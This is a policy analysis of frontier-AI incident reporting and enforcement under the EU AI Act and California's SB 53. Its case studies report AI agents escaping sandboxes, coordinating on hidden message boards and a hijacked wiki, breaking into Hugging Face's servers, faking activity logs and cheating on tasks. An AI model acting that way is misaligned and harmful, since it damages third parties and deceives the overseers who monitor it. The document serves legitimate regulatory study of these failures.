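The EU AI Act lets technical standards supply the missing detail. Providers can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, is available. Under Article 40 of the Act, a company that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. A company that follows the code of practice gets no such presumption.

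Frontier developers don't seem to have a harmonised standard for Article 55 yet. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), two European standards bodies, announced exceptional measures to get delayed AI standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. But the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, describes that work as supporting the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software. For general-purpose models, MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission put off standards to test the Code first.

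Guidance has begun to appear on particular points. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a detailed checklist. The checklist shows that general rules can be turned into specific items for an inspector to check. But because it concerns who does the work, it doesn't settle how strong filters or security measures must be.

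Other work focuses on what models can do. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and Concordia AI have set up a working group on such evaluations with experts from China, the EU, the UK and the US. Common tests would help the office decide whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, but they wouldn't show whether its safeguards work at that level.

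Under the Code, signatories are to explain how far their security follows international standards or other guidance. The Code gives the example of a report by RAND, an American research institute, on securing model weights. The AI Office is also collecting information itself. Mätzler reports that the Office's first requests in August included extra questions about Article 55 for the providers of the most capable models. If the Office compares the answers, it could form its own view of good practice.

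### Would fixed measures age?

The usual reply to complaints about vagueness is that more precise rules would soon be out of date. The recitals of the European Commission's chapter say that readers should interpret the rules by their purpose because AI develops so quickly, and that a company which gets equal or better results by more efficient means deserves recognition. The independent experts who led the drafting wanted regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office in between.

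The definition of outside attackers is precise, but it can become outdated. Ten professionals with €1 million were a formidable group in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could produce a working attack on a major browser. With access to a model like that, a group of the same size and budget could do much more. If companies keep planning for the attackers of 2025, their security will fall behind what current attackers can do.

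The AI Office could avoid much of this problem by putting numbers in guidance that it can revise, though a two-year review would be slow for this field. It could also require a result and let the company choose the method. For example, safeguards against biological misuse might have to withstand 200 hours of attack by experts using the best AI tools of the day. This test would get harder as the tools improved, without anyone rewriting it.

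Choosing the number is harder because there is no agreed way to measure a safeguard's strength. A minimum of 200 hours would be little more than a guess, and a bad guess could lead companies to focus on passing the test at the expense of better protection. It would be more cautious to have every provider report the same few measurements, such as how long experts took to defeat its safeguards, and to set a minimum once the office had seen a year or two of results. Until a minimum is set, a provider with mediocre safeguards has a fair chance of defending them as adequate.

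## Reporting incidents, and whether the duties reach unreleased models

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both require developers to report certain incidents, but neither clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone when its models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. SB 53 covers unreleased models but generally doesn't require a report until someone is hurt. The EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold for harm, but its duties for general-purpose models apply to models on the market.

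### Critical safety incidents in California

SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires every frontier developer to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to OES:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
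3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". An evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour doesn't count.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm, which is strange in a law whose findings call for prompt warning of "emerging risks". If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help novices make a dangerous virus, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft until it led to a death or injury.

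The normal deadline is 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But the 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. After the theft, the company could believe that an attack was days away and still have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone. (It would probably call the FBI anyway.)

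The form that OES must provide requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. Members of the public can file reports too, so a company attacked by someone else's model doesn't have to wait for the developer to report the incident. OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

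The reports are exempt from California's public records law. OES or the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information. Because so few companies are frontier developers, OES may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

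*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California's law does. An event outside that definition is therefore not a critical safety incident under any of the three laws.

### Serious incidents in the EU

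Article 55(1)(c) requires a provider to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The provider must report without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

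- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

If a hospital's AI system gives a wrong dose and one patient dies, the event fits this definition. It would not normally fit SB 53's definition, because nobody lost control of the model and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

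The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into numbers, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out. California's rules are much less demanding on most points:

| What happened | First report under the Code | Report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if the harm is catastrophic |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | 15 days, if a breach involving weights injures someone or the harm is catastrophic |
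| One death | 10 days | 15 days, if loss of control or a breach involving weights caused it |
| Serious harm to property | 15 days | 15 days, if the damage exceeds $1 billion |
| A model deceives its developer, but causes no harm | No deadline | 15 days, if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk |

In its first report, a signatory must describe what it knows of the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence and its own response. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By the final report, it must have analysed the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and described related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses. It must keep the records for at least five years.

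The European Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice. If companies expected a fine after every report, they would have a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.

The Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list them. A company could argue that a break-in which caused none of the four listed harms was not a serious incident, despite the Code's deadline.

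### Does the EU law cover a model that nobody can buy?

Developers often use a model internally for months before selling it, and they never sell some models. The EU AI Act doesn't state whether it covers this internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo written for Apollo Research, examines the arguments on both sides.

The case against covering unreleased models starts with the Act's wording on scope. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models "on the market". For AI systems, meaning the products and tools built around models, it also applies when a company puts one "into service", which the Act defines to include the company's own use. The article on scope doesn't use that phrase for models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the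 market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service.

Pistillo concedes that several of these provisions "seem to leave no doubt" on the surface, but he offers three replies.

Pistillo first argues that "the market" may be wider than it sounds. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Another EU regulation defines commercial activity to include use in a firm's own business, and the Commission's guidelines give a model used for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. The guidelines are useful evidence because the Commission enforces the rules. Pistillo admits, however, that this reading stretches the natural meaning of the words.

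He finds his argument about integration more persuasive. If a developer gives engineers in its Dublin office a coding assistant built on an unreleased model, it has put an AI system into service for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97 of the Act, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as being on the market. Article 55 would therefore apply to the model even though no customer can buy it. Most internal use would involve a system of this kind, because a model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work.

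Finally, he replies that covering internal AI systems except those built on general-purpose models would not fit the Act's purpose, because the Act would then regulate the weaker tools and leave out the most capable ones.

A company might argue that its model is exempt under Article 2(6), which covers models and systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, because a recital separates scientific research from research aimed at products. He borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which counts work as scientific if it is done in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and counts scaling up a production process as product research. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but a model that speeds up the training of the company's next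 product would not. He accepts that the line is blurry, since the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale and a discovery from basic research can end up in a product.

The argument about integration depends on a recital, which can help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. Recital 97 also contains an exception for a model used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. That exception may not help a frontier developer much, since a model that writes the code for the developer's commercial products is arguably essential to them. The Act's reference to use in the EU also sets a geographical limit, so a developer could try to stay outside the Act by keeping a model and its output away from the developer's European staff.

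SB 53 avoids most of these problems because its definition of a frontier model depends on training computation and doesn't mention release. For a model trained with enough computation to meet both thresholds, the position is roughly this:

| What the developer does with the model | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it, but never uses or sells it | Probably exempt under Article 2(8) | Covered |
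| Lets staff in Dublin use it for everyday work | Covered on Pistillo's reading, but unsettled | Covered |
| Keeps the model and its output outside the EU | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Tests it, then sells it in the EU | Covered, and the Code requires a risk assessment before release | Covered |

Even Pistillo's reading leaves a large gap, because he accepts that Article 2(8) exempts at least some testing before a company starts using a model. During testing, developers deliberately look for the worst that a model can do.

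### California's confidential summaries

SB 53 requires a large developer to send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The developer must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to OES in writing.

The word "any" weakens the duty, because the developer only has to summarise whatever assessments it happened to make. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum requirements for these assessments, a company has a reason to assess less, as it has a reason to test less before a release.

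OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause that lets it pass incident reports to the Legislature and the federal government doesn't mention the summaries. Restricting access makes some sense, because a summary might reveal how to defeat a company's security. But Arnold and Llerena object that internal assessments are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters to national security, which is mainly the federal government's responsibility.

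Quarterly summaries are also a poor way to give prompt warning of a problem. If a model begins to misbehave in May and the people who write the assessments don't know, the June summary won't report it, and the next one won't arrive until September. A very similar sequence of misbehaviour and missed signs occurred at OpenAI in 2026, although nobody outside the company and OES knows what its summaries contained.

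### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face.

In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it didn't plan to release. In many training exercises, agents using these models were supposed to work alone and without internet access. On 12 May an agent left a note for others on a shared internal service, which gradually became an unauthorised message board. Some agents also reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed signs of both in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. Their repairs accidentally wiped the message board. OpenAI then restarted its tests, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board.

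The tests measured how well models could hack, so OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it applies to the versions customers use. The agents had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Stuck agents looked for the answers, guessed that Hugging Face might have them, and broke into its servers over several days from 10 July. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. They obtained some private data and many passwords and other credentials.

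No human told the agents to do this. Some refused to take part, and others carried on after noting in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, as OpenAI (2026) explained in an update to its first announcement. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

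### Was it a critical safety incident?

SB 53 covers the research model even though OpenAI never released it, assuming its training used more than 10^26 operations. It probably did, since OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The categories that require injury don't apply because nobody was hurt, and the attack didn't cause catastrophic harm. That leaves the deception category, which applies only if an incident meets all three of its elements.

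Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought it uncertain whether the agents had used deceptive techniques against their developer, OpenAI. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide it, and they may simply have been using every available means to solve a task. Stronger evidence came in late August from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate. According to Mission Local, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a clear example of deceiving whoever monitors it.

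**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the statute expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which seems too broad. Arnold and Llerena also think the incident arguably meets this element. The message board first appeared during training, which isn't an evaluation.

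Arnold and Llerena consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to demonstrate. The financial damage was limited, and stealing a set of test answers is far from causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible damage to some extent, so greater hacking skill can't be enough by itself.

A reasonable argument on the other side is that the statute's test is what the behaviour demonstrates about risk, whether or not the damage has happened. Hundreds of agents had escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions both kinds of conduct. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities present the possibility of losing control, so it would find it awkward to argue that the incident demonstrated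 no material increase in risk.

OES took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, an OES deputy director, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow's answer was defensible, particularly since he gave it 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings. But once the evidence of faked logs was public, whether the incident met the threshold depended almost entirely on how one interprets "materially increased".

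Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company has to settle such questions before it knows whether it must report. Working out whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk has risen, takes an investigation, and a report is meant to give the government the information to start one.

A different answer from OES would have produced little information. If the 15 days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI found the connection between its models and the attack, it had until 4 August to send a confidential form with a short statement. It published more than that on 21 July. The duty could have mattered more if the 15 days had started in late May, when an OpenAI team first noticed the agents' behaviour. A report would then have been due in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. However, SB 53 doesn't specify whether a company "discovers" an incident when one team sees something odd or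 when somebody senior understands it. There was also even less evidence of catastrophic risk in May.

### Was it a serious incident?

The usual view is that the EU's reporting rules did not cover the breach. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters argues that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market and that Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. The research model was unreleased and the test was internal.

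That reasoning works well for the research model. Pistillo's argument about integration would not change the result unless OpenAI had also used the model in Europe.

That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already released the model, so the July test did not take place "prior to" its arrival on the market. Article 55(1)(c) also doesn't limit the reporting duty to incidents at customers' premises. OpenAI could reply that the version tested, with its safeguards reduced, was not the version on sale, or that GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part in the incident.

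The next element is harm. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is hardly critical infrastructure in the way a power grid is. Whether the damage to its property was "serious" is debatable. A breach of duties protecting fundamental rights is easier to argue, because the agents obtained private data and EU data protection law protects a fundamental right, but this would depend on whose data it was and whether anyone broke that law. The Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits the facts much better than anything in the Act's definition.

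If the Code's five-day deadline applied from 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July to file. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public. Anthropic had by then disclosed incidents of its own. By the officials' account, OpenAI informed the Commission before the 25 July deadline, no later than the day after it connected its models to the attack.

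It is hard to tell how much the law had to do with this. Both companies had signed the Code, and the AI Office was days away from gaining its enforcement powers, so they had good reasons to stay on friendly terms with it. But the companies gave a private briefing rather than a formal report, and they decided what to include. By October the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information, and legal experts were still disputing whether the Act applied, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

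### Other incidents

On 30 July Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had got into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records. Meta also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either.

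The timing suggests that one company's disclosure can lead others to search their records, or at least to publish what they find. It also suggests that such incidents were more common than anyone outside the industry knew. KQED observes that officials in Sacramento and Washington can't tell how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

A case in Germany is more troubling because OpenAI did not volunteer it. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They used it for two months to pass each other about 18,000 messages, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the incident, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after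 its leaders learned of it.

OpenAI also sent the Commission an incident report, but the Commission would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay" and the agents had been active since the spring. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told reporters that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

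Nobody has explained which duty, if any, OpenAI was fulfilling. As TNW points out, the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines obviously applies. The agents may also have been running on unreleased models, which raises the same question of scope as the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI may have decided that it was safer to file a report than to argue about whether it had to. If companies generally do that, the vagueness of the EU's definition matters less than it seems to, at least while a regulator with the power to fine them is paying attention.

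The wiki takeover was even less likely to qualify under SB 53, because writing on a site that anyone can edit is little evidence of a risk of mass casualties. It would still have been useful for a regulator to know about in June, because it showed that agents meant to work separately would find places to coordinate. Agents did the same inside OpenAI's network before they attacked Hugging Face.

### The investigation that OpenAI allowed

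OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access to evidence from the Hugging Face incident, and they published a joint report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical account. This went well beyond what SB 53 requires. But OpenAI set tight terms, which Mission Local describes.

The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. That period includes the main attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the first messages on 12 May and the signs an OpenAI team noticed later that month. It also leaves out most of the week from 13 to 19 July, when, according to OpenAI, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

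The investigators could study the models' behaviour, but they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. Nathan Calvin praised their work but said it left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". To its credit, OpenAI admits in its own account that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs, but no outsider has publicly checked the rest of that account. California's Attorney General is investigating the breach and may be able to check it.

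A final report under the Code would have to cover some of the topics that OpenAI put off limits. It must analyse the root cause, including any failure of the company's safeguards, and describe any connected patterns that the company's monitoring had detected. The company would still write the report, and the public might not see it.

### Proposals to widen the duties

Arnold and Llerena would lower the threshold for a basic report. They want developers to report theft of a model or loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose a security failure. Evidence of deception would be enough to require a report, but not necessary. They would also let an agency refine the list as people learn which events matter, and demand details after a serious one. Their unanswered questions about the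 Hugging Face breach show what a short statement leaves out, including how strong the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to detect the attack, and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

An obvious objection is that an agency could receive more reports than it can handle. METR had found a few months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a developer ran 100,000 tests a week and models broke the rules in 1% of them, that developer alone would have to file 1,000 reports a week under a duty to report every case. OES would struggle to find the important ones, and developers might stop looking for other violations.

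Arnold and Llerena suggest varying the form of the report with the seriousness of the event. Companies could combine minor events in periodic, anonymised summaries. For a serious event, they could send a brief notice at once and a full account after they have dealt with it. This seems sensible, though someone still has to decide what is serious. Unauthorised access to someone else's system would be a workable trigger, because a company can usually establish that it happened without deciding whether a model meant to deceive anyone.

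Küsters wants the European Commission and the AI Office to clarify how companies should report incidents that occur in testing before release. The clarification could come through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones. Guidance would be quick, but it can't create a duty that Article 2(8) excludes. If Article 2(8) does exempt these tests, only an amendment to the Act or a voluntary commitment could cover them.

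Although OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, it asked California on 21 August 2026 to extend the law to models in training and evaluation (TNW, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout the development process so that models can't get around internal controls.

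These substantive duties would also close a gap in SB 53. The statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model that misbehaves early in training may not yet be covered by the definition.

OpenAI's wording is still fairly narrow. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the German wiki incident, where the agents didn't have to bypass any security controls and found nothing confidential. It also would not cover the theft of model weights if the theft had not yet harmed anyone.

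Some people doubted OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the cost of compliance could become a "moat" that protects established developers from smaller ones, though he added that the safeguards might still be necessary. Few start-ups can afford to train a model above SB 53's threshold, which weakens his concern. Calvin welcomed OpenAI's request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI.

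The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. Politico doubted that the changes could pass in time, and none appears to have passed.

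## Who checks compliance and what they can do

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can question a developer, test its model, demand changes, take the model off the European market and fine the company, though the Commission formally takes the heavier decisions. Under SB 53, California can seek only a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Officials in both places get most of their information from the companies themselves, so these powers achieve little if nobody can tell when a company's account is wrong.

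### From a conversation to a fine

The European Commission's mildest step is to hold technical talks with developers. It calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where talks are not sufficient. The talks began in the year before it could enforce the duties. They are quick, and an engineer may be franker in a meeting than a lawyer would be in a formal reply. But developers can decline to answer questions in these talks.

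Article 91 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission formally request the documents that a company had to draw up under the Act and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation first. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request, and the company then risks a fine.

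The office can also test a model itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it can do so when the information from the company isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules in force since 10 August, lists the kinds of access that officials can demand:

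- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running;
- every level of access that the company gives its own employees.

The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging of the testers' activity if the integrity or confidentiality of the test requires it. With those logs, a company could collect the test questions and train its next model to answer them well.

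The European Commission's power to demand changes comes from Article 93, which is oddly drafted. The Commission's *Article 93* lets it request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, but doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't set that condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, and requires only that these steps be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, it makes it easier for the Commission to remove a model from the market than to require a safeguard such as a better filter. A court would probably expect the Commission to try the safeguard first, and a company facing withdrawal would probably offer one.

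During talks with the AI Office, a company can also offer binding commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can accept them and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their behaviour and the Commission makes no finding that they broke the law.

Before opening a case, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a violation seems likely on a first look. This is the closest either regime comes to a power to stop a dangerous launch. But the office normally receives a company's report on a new model by the day of release, so officials would have to read it and reach a decision within hours, unless they had been warned in an earlier conversation.

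Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. Hiding a bad test result from the office can therefore lead to as large a fine as the underlying violation.

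Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission takes into account how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each information request restarts this period, up to a limit that is normally ten years.

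### What the office has done since August

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described what the office wanted to know from developers of the most advanced models:

- how they protect models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
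- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Not every developer received these questions, because the office had already been in close contact with some. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative". He takes the requests to mean that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

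The Commission took a harder tone in September, after the takeover of the German wiki became public. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that developers should get "their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. But a recall would have been a poor remedy for the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents were running on a research model that OpenAI had never released and so could not recall.

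On 9 October the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the office, held a special meeting about models escaping control. The other subjects listed by the European Commission were AI systems that improve themselves and how well people can monitor what models are doing. Virkkunen told the panel that the August requests covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (Constantin, 2026).

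The office also sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for more detail about the summer's breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Both companies had already given it documents voluntarily, but it judged the documents insufficient.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026).

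A fine can come years after a case opens. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's duties taking effect in August 2023, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year. It first fined X in December 2025, about two years after the case began, for €120 million. At that pace, a decision about the summer's breaches would come around the end of 2028.

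Christoph argues that the early platform cases were still useful because companies that had treated compliance as a formality took it more seriously once the Commission began asking detailed questions. If the same is true for AI, the August requests may matter more than any eventual fine. The requests cover every recipient's current practice, whereas a case about July 2026 concerns only two companies and systems they will have replaced long before the case ends.

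### The dispute over the Act's reach

OpenAI and Anthropic may never have to defend their safeguards if they can show that the EU AI Act didn't apply. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Lawyers who doubt that it does point to its exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market.

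People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this reading, because the risks a provider must assess include those that come from developing a model. Both companies already sold powerful models in Europe, so they had that duty for at least some of their models. But the duty applies to each model separately. A provider of one released model doesn't obviously have to assess the risks of a different model it is still testing, and if it did, the exemption would cover very little.

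The companies could also argue that the Commission can't punish conduct that ended before its power to fine developers began on 2 August. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic announced its incidents on 30 July. The Commission's best reply might be that a violation continues for as long as a company relies on a poor risk assessment, even after 2 August. The procedural rules expressly provide for continuing conduct.

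The office has a stronger legal basis for asking questions than for imposing a fine. To judge whether the models on sale comply, it can ask how a company contains and secures models, without first settling whether the exemption covers a particular test. The companies could also end any case by offering binding commitments. That might improve safety sooner than a fine would, but it would leave the next developer unsure what the Act covers.

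### Forty people and some borrowed experts

According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before its powers took effect. Tens of models may now be above the EU's computing threshold. If the office had 30 models to supervise, it would have little more than one safety specialist for each. These specialists would have to read incident reports, assess security and prepare cases against companies with large legal departments.

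Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. Christoph reports that it recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Since then, the AI Omnibus has added to the office's work by making it the supervisor of most AI systems that companies build on their own models.

Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 people to the Scientific Panel in June. Most work in academia, so supervision is not their main job. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model by simple majority, or 31 votes if all 60 members take part. An alert can lead to an information request, an evaluation or an order to change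 the model. The panel can also seek information with the support of a third of its members, or 20 people. A group outside the Commission therefore has some ability to start an inquiry that officials might prefer to postpone for political reasons.

The Commission can also appoint experts to run evaluations for it, but good evaluators often already work with the companies. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it shrinks an already small group of evaluators. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, and is also helping to develop biological evaluations for the AI Office. The rule does not automatically exclude SecureBio, but the Commission would have to explain why SecureBio was independent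 enough to judge OpenAI's next model.

### California's single enforcer

Under SB 53, OES receives the reports and the Attorney General has the power to act on them. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal for incident reports and for large developers' summaries of risk from internal use. OES has experts to read these submissions, but the statute gives it no power to inspect a company, test a model, demand a fuller answer or impose a penalty.

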